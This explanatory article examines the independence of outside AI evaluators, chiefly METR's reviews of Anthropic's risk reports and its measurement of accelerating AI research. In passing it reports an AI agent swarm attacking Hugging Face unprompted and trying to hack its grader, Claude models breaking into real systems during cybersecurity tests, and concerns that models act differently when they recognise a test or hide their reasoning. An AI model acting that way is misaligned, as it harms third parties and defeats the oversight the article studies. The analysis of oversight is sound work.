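# The independence of third-party evaluators that oversee AI labs

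## What third-party evaluators do and what would make them oversight bodies

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the AI labs that test the labs' models or examine their safety practices. The labs are the few companies building the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. An evaluator might give a model hours of programming work to see how far it gets alone, attack the software a lab uses to monitor its own AI systems, or report flaws in a lab's argument that a model is safe. Nearly all of this work needs the lab's cooperation, because outsiders can't run a model the lab hasn't released.

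Most of the argument is about METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"). It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who had previously worked at OpenAI. The centre hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead the team, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. She still runs METR. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and it became a separate nonprofit under its present name that December, according to METR's own record from the time.

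For most of its history, METR has measured what AI agents can do. An agent is a model that acts on a computer over many steps instead of answering a single question. The abilities METR is interested in range from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, its staff have also asked whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. In 2026 this work went well beyond testing models. METR staff reviewed Anthropic's published arguments about risk, spent weeks looking for weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and in November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

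Other evaluators include Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Testing, auditing and overseeing

A test measures whether a model can do a particular task under particular conditions. An audit is an assessment against stated criteria by someone with enough access to verify the claims, and it ends in a formal conclusion that others may rely on. An oversight body has four things that an organisation can lack even after years of running excellent tests: a mandate to examine the lab, access that the lab cannot withdraw, a duty to report, and findings that have consequences.

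They also need not all belong to one organisation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he used the US Federal Aviation Administration as a comparison. So an evaluator with no power of its own could still be part of real oversight, provided somebody with power had to act on its findings.

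In 2024, when some people had begun to think of METR as an auditor, it explained on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations", and said the work had provided no meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a decision to deploy. METR's access was also too limited. OpenAI had given it several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. METR also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, which can change how well it performs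 at a particular task. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that a reliable judgement of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities would require both the final model and fine-tuning.

Some of this has since changed. METR now publishes its reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Access and disclosure have both improved a great deal, but the mandate has not. METR wrote in 2024 that its growth into the role would depend partly on whether governments required labs to admit evaluators, and its 2026 arrangement with Anthropic exists because Anthropic offered it. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that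 Anthropic cannot revoke.

### Independence and the five threats to it

Suppose a government did give an evaluator all four features. The public would still want to know whether to believe it.

An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties to the lab do not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no ties likely to influence it. An evaluator can have either without the other. Someone with a dozen friends at a lab may still judge its models honestly, while someone with no visible ties may be hoping for a job there. Outsiders can't inspect a state of mind, so they argue about appearance. El Destape reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. This is a doubt about appearance, and it can be reasonable without showing that any METR finding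 was wrong.

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could make an evaluator's judgement less accurate, whether or not it does. METR commits to reducing such conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Disclosure lets readers discount a conclusion, but they can't tell from it how large the discount should be.

Accountants have worked on the problem of independence for far longer than AI evaluators have. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants sorts threats to independence into five kinds, each with an obvious counterpart in AI.

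- Self-interest: the evaluator stands to gain or lose by the result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents a satirical case. The co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of the man they had pitched as an investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up.
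- Self-review: the evaluator judges something it helped to make. METR prototyped the idea that developers should scale their planned safeguards to the capabilities they measure, and many labs have since adopted policies built on it. When METR assesses a lab's risk arguments under such a policy, it is partly marking a scheme of its own.
- Advocacy: the evaluator promotes the lab's position so far that its objectivity suffers. In September 2026, weeks after Anthropic had proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, Apollo Research published a case for doing exactly that. Apollo's reasons may well be good. But an organisation that has argued in public for a lab's plan will find it awkward to report that the lab carried the plan out badly.
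- Familiarity: long or close acquaintance makes the evaluator too sympathetic. METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts lab staff.
- Intimidation: pressure, real or perceived, deters the evaluator from judging freely. Nobody has to utter a threat. It is enough for the evaluator to suspect that a harsh report means no invitation next time. Bak-Coleman argues that the operating conditions drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, cannot deal with this use of future access.

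An accountant who cannot reduce a threat to their independence to an acceptable level is supposed to decline the work. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if it were held to an auditor's legal standard. That may be right, but recusal works only if another qualified evaluator is available. Few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model well, and if the best informed of them steps aside, a lab may get a weaker evaluator or none.

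### Why the speed of AI development became something to monitor

Evaluators at first mostly asked how capable a given model was, but by 2026 they were also asking how quickly the next one would arrive. Research acceleration is how much faster a lab improves its models because AI helps with the research. In its extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

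People use the second term loosely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In that sense, he writes, it is "starting to happen" across the industry. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled the work and AI mostly assisted them, so it had not happened there by the stricter definition. Evaluators can try to measure acceleration now, while the strict definition describes a possible future.

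The speed of AI progress matters for safety because safeguards take time to develop. If a lab needs six months to develop and test a safeguard, but the model that requires it is ready in three, the lab has to wait or proceed without it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. He added that most of the research happens inside the labs, where outside observers and policymakers cannot get a good sense of the rate. That summer, 1,224 lab employees signed an open letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress.

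*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, uses an analogy from arms control to explain why it is hard to check from outside what AI labs are doing. The nuclear powers could agree to cap missiles because satellites can count them, but a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Released models are of limited help, since the labs keep stronger ones for internal use. This is perhaps the best reason for letting evaluators in, and it applies even to people who think the present evaluators are compromised, because whoever does the measuring has to see internal data.

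Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to further safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. One threshold concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. This gives an evaluator a stated criterion to hold the lab to, which an audit needs and a measurement alone does not provide. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in November 2026 that, on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings, Anthropic already appeared to have crossed this threshold.

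That was her own reading, however, and Anthropic makes the official determination. McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Crossing a threshold may also constrain the company less than it once would have. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, put to Amodei. One is that version 3 of the policy abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. An outside evaluator can report that Anthropic has reached a threshold, but Anthropic set the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and can change the consequences.

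### Amodei's proposal and the dispute over closeness

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that this growth was accelerating. The second was an incident that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. He thought that more capable agents with the same misalignment could cause catastrophic damage.

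Amodei proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Amodei named METR as an example. These teams would verify that the lab keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training processes that produce them. He called embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals, and he asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

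The practical details went further than the labs' earlier arrangements with evaluators. The teams would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

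The heads of competing labs quickly expressed support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. It is doubtful how much these endorsements bind anyone. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that of the two only Altman promised anything specific. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five principles for legislation.

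The main argument for working this close to a lab is that an evaluator would otherwise miss problems. Outside teams used to receive a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only the lab's own staff are using it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but that doesn't affect whether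 the argument is sound.

Amodei had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, criticizes this comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), noting that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid lab employees, doing similar work on the same data, to end up applying for jobs at the lab. He considers Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001, a closer parallel.

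The Andersen case, though, supports a narrower claim than Karpf's: compulsory access does not protect an evaluator's judgement if the evaluator depends on the company in other ways. US securities law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, and the audit failed anyway. Enron chose and paid Andersen as its auditor, and also bought lucrative consulting from the firm. METR takes no payment from the labs it evaluates, which removes one of those ties but leaves others.

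Bank supervisors show that overseers can work closely with an institution and still have authority over it. They work among the bank's employees and learn what employees know, and the bank cannot remove them for an unwelcome report. An embedded team from METR may learn just as much, but Anthropic can remove it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day after Apollo's case for embedding, warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the labs' decisions.

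## How METR reviewed Anthropic's own claims about risk

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims about risk for more than a year before any METR staff had a desk at Anthropic. METR lists five of these reviews, published between October 2025 and November 2026. Each examines all or part of a risk report, in which a lab publishes its argument and evidence about how dangerous its models are.

Reviewing Anthropic's claims is a narrower job than working out the danger from scratch. Anthropic picks the claims and supplies most of the evidence, and METR judges whether the evidence supports them. METR may point out a danger that Anthropic has overlooked, but it doesn't set out to find such dangers.

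### How a review works

Anthropic arranged the first review as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model would act on its own against human wishes and so contribute to a later catastrophe. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) details the process.

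On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent a draft of its report to a small team at METR. The team could read the passages that Anthropic meant to remove from the public version and could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a draft critique of the report by one of Anthropic's internal teams.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked it to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly suppress an ability relevant to the policy's thresholds. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact people privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

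Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts for about two months. Anthropic rewrote parts of its report in response to METR's objections, and METR then reviewed the rewritten version. Because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also read METR's review before it was published, but made no changes to it.

METR rates each major claim on three dimensions. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the lab is suitably confident in it. Adequacy of information measures whether the lab explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Agreement measures whether METR believes the claim, based on the report or anything else it knows. METR can therefore agree with a conclusion while thinking the argument for it is poor. It also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning that the objection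 is likely to change the key conclusion.

### The survey of sixteen staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The claim covered research in every field, but Anthropic focused on AI research, which it understands best. It supported the claim by arguing that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields.

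Anthropic would normally have used tests to show the first of these, but its models had "saturated" most of its autonomy tests, meaning they scored too well for the tests to show their limits. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "under 50%".

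If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was 1%, and Anthropic's survey result would have been the same. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting staff give any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

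Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Someone may be less willing to defend an alarming answer in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic had also told staff at the top of the survey that it was a main input on whether the model needed a stricter tier of safeguards, and had labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can answer such questions accurately in any case, because of its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

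Anthropic had only tried to rule out full automation, so a better survey would not have been enough. If an AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while humans still decided what to study, progress might speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers. METR also wanted to see an argument for treating AI research as the early warning for other fields. It thought this approach was probably right, but had not looked into it deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

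METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It still agreed, because more evidence had emerged since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in the key fields. The public had also been using it for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Some of what Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported the claim that the risk was very low, but METR did not think it was sufficient.

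METR was right to separate the two questions, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But months of uneventful public use can't help anyone decide whether to release a model, because they come after the release. METR began this review on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, when readers learned that Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 had been inadequate. By then they needed to know about its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the risk report nor its own review applied to that model.

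### What had changed by November

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic had also updated its threshold for AI research, according to the opening chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. A lab can cross such a threshold with humans still in charge, so this kind of threshold addresses much of what METR had found missing in May. Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and invited METR to examine that claim.

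METR had far more information this time. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR also read the private version of the risk report, which differed from the public one on the most important point. In public, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report,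 METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A figure of 1.97 is less than two, but readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was some way short of its threshold, when the company privately thought it might already have passed it. Only someone with access to the private version could have noticed this. It is probably the clearest case in these reviews of an outsider telling the public something it needed to know.

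METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had mostly criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, whereas this review questioned a decision with practical consequences. 80,000 Hours reports that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

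This shows METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic only to a limited extent. Anthropic also used the word "plausible" in the private report, so on this point METR was publishing a doubt that the company already had. METR's stronger evidence was the direct measurement of acceleration that it released the same day, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

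### Five reviews and five agreements

The remaining two reviews covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' wishes. In March, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, so it relied on hindsight in March as it did in May.

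The review of 20 October covered the same kind of risk in the August report, in which Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say that they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had less material than in the pilot a year earlier, when it had the checklist, the follow-up answers and at least one interview, so its reviews have not grown steadily deeper.

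| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the level of risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Anthropic may be overconfident that it would notice misaligned reasoning |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Opus 4.6 may behave differently when it recognises a test |
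| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, on outside evidence | Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Agreed | Problems with the methodology |
| 5 November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, threshold not reached | Agreed | Anthropic may have crossed the threshold already |

METR has never rejected Anthropic's overall conclusion on catastrophic risk. In October 2025 it rated 16 individual claims, agreeing with 14 and "mostly" agreeing with two. In May 2026 it agreed with four out of five and was "uncertain" about the fifth, that Anthropic could consider the risk low for now because Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation. METR didn't grade any objection as critical in either review.

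This record is hard to explain as simple leniency, because METR wrote in its summary, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," and told the public about a miscounted survey answer.

It is harder to rule out a subtler kind of leniency, in which a reviewer is strict about methods but timid about conclusions. Such a reviewer would produce roughly the record that METR has. Criticism of a survey causes a lab some embarrassment and perhaps leads to a redesign, while a finding that its model poses a serious risk of catastrophe could stop a product launch.

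But an honest and courageous reviewer would also have agreed if the claims were true, and they probably were. METR's own tests and the public's experience both suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do what people feared. If the risk was low all five times, METR's five agreements are almost no evidence of how it would behave if the risk were high. A case in which Anthropic was badly wrong about a catastrophic risk would be much more informative, but none of the five is known to be one.

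Readers also see only the issues that remain at publication. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had addressed many of its objections by then. That is a good reason to remove issues, and arguably the main benefit of reviewing a draft, but someone who reads only the final version can't tell which objections Anthropic addressed and which METR dropped. METR handled this better in March and May 2026, when it published one review of the report as Anthropic had first submitted it and another that took account of revisions, and recommended that people read the former.

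Readers have even less to go on when a review is never published. Anthropic could veto the May review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. Other reviews may never start. In August, thezvi (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an external review of the risk report but had not done so.

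### Relying on evidence from the lab

METR's independence would be of little use if the evidence it received was wrong, as it sometimes was. During the 2025 review, Anthropic told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR cared because a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. But METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from older models to newer ones.

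In a similar case in the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material to send to METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

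These look like honest mistakes, and Anthropic reported them itself. In both cases the company looked again because METR wanted something from it, which is a benefit of having an outside reviewer, but only when the lab is willing to look. A lab that wanted to mislead METR in 2025 could have stuck to its first answer about training pressure, and a single interview with a volunteer would have been unlikely to expose the deception. When METR published the pilot, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

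METR has since gained better ways to check Anthropic's claims. By autumn 2026 it was conducting about fifteen interviews instead of one, and using internal data to calculate figures that it would once have had to take from a summary. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and encouraged its own employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. People with this access can find information that nobody thought to send them or that somebody preferred not to send, and deceiving them would take the cooperation of many more employees than before.

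None of the five reviews benefited from this arrangement, however. Jurkovic and colleagues note that Anthropic engaged them before announcing it, and that they did not have the access it promised. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the November work was also separate from the arrangement. So far, no one has publicly tested whether embedded staff can catch a lab that is trying to mislead them.

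Financial auditors can also protect themselves by checking a company's claims with outsiders. For example, they can ask its bank how much cash it has. METR's closest equivalents have been its own testing and the experience of everyone who uses a released model, and these are what persuaded it in May. But public use provides no evidence about models that Anthropic keeps to itself. By November, according to 80,000 Hours, there were three internal models more capable than any the public had seen. As more of the risk comes from models like these, METR will depend more on what it can see inside the company.

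The public is in a worse position to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that for the most part no one knows how convincing the data behind METR's November findings is, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

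Full access and full publication would not solve a problem that METR's Ajeya Cotra has raised in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI labs is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A team embedded at Anthropic in February could have read all 16 survey responses and every follow-up message. It would have found the miscounted answer sooner, but the survey would still have been its only evidence of whether Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job.

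## How METR measured the speed of AI development inside Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in earlier years. It also wanted to know how much of the increase was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon keep progress from speeding up further. METR set out to measure this for itself, rather than to check a claim that Anthropic had chosen.

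In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He added that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions, and Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods. But Anthropic controlled what evidence METR saw and what part of it METR could publish.

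### Whose numbers they were

METR got more access than it had expected. According to the summary thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks from the tests. METR also saw records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years, how much computing power the training had used, how many people worked on it, and which staff had contributed to which advances. Anthropic also shared what it spent on running AI agents, how much code its teams produced, staff answers to internal surveys, documents about research AI had done by itself, and forecasts for a future model.

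The interviews with about fifteen employees had a wide scope, fixed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called this off midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. If a lab promises to shift its efforts towards safety, the division of compute is one of the first things an outsider would want to check.

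Nearly all the raw figures were therefore Anthropic's own, including the benchmark scores behind the main estimate. METR decided how to fit a trend to them, weighed the possible explanations and judged how confident to be. But it couldn't repeat the tests because, according to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. A false score would have had to be consistent with the training records and with what fifteen employees told METR. That made deliberate deception harder, but it didn't rule out honest mistakes like those found in METR's earlier work with Anthropic.

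METR also relied on Anthropic to help it understand the data. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR would probably have made worse mistakes without them, but it learned how to interpret the evidence partly from employees of the company it was assessing.

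### From benchmark scores to a growth rate

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models all score close to zero on a hard one and later models all score close to 100% on an easy one. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid this problem by combining the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which it can also calculate for models it has not released.

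METR estimated how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen before October 2025 and how fast they had risen since. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

METR could place an unreleased model on this timeline by the date Anthropic made it available to most of its employees. Three recent models were especially important. METR knew them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

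METR's estimate was higher than the figure of 1.7 that Anthropic had published in its system card (the technical document that a lab releases with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its data on newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The unreleased models also changed the shape of the trend. thezvi writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The distinction matters because a steeper trend would leave a lab less time to prepare for every later model, not just one. According to Brinsa, the newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from public data, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators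 access, whatever one thinks of the terms.

The estimate is much less certain than "1.9" makes it look, because METR got different answers when it analysed the scores in different ways.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
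| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. The interval therefore doesn't establish that progress has sped up by at least half.

One of those assumptions is about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as big a step as a rise from 140 to 150 depends on this assumption. Suppose a new model solves fifty tasks that the previous one could not. The advance is small if all fifty were only slightly harder than what the previous model could do, and large if they were spread over a wide range of difficulty. METR said that most of the alternatives it tried fit the data about equally well. The bottom of the range, 1.1, would mean there was barely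 any acceleration.

The estimate of 1.4 has a different problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When a model passes nearly every task in a benchmark, its score depends on the few it still fails, and small chance differences in those tasks can change the score considerably.

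METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models, on tasks that can be specified precisely, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team held this view, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR based the judgement on AECI and other evidence, some of which it could not publish.

METR said it might be underestimating the acceleration if recent signs of still faster growth continue, or if AI takes over more of the research. It also said it might be overestimating the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The last of these is a serious possibility, since a return to normal speed after a slow period would also look like acceleration.

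METR had not expected this result. It wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends on increasing compute. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR changed its mind on seeing the data, which counts in favour of its independence in fact, though this would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see the data too.

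### Ruling out compute

Anthropic was surely using more compute, but that alone doesn't explain the faster progress. Labs were already increasing their training compute before October 2025, so the earlier growth rate includes the benefit of those increases. If a lab multiplies its compute by four every year, for example, the added compute contributes to progress each year but doesn't make it accelerate. Compute could explain a doubling of the pace only if it had started growing faster.

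METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. This is its firmest finding about causes, and outsiders could not have reached it because labs don't usually publish how much compute they use for each model.

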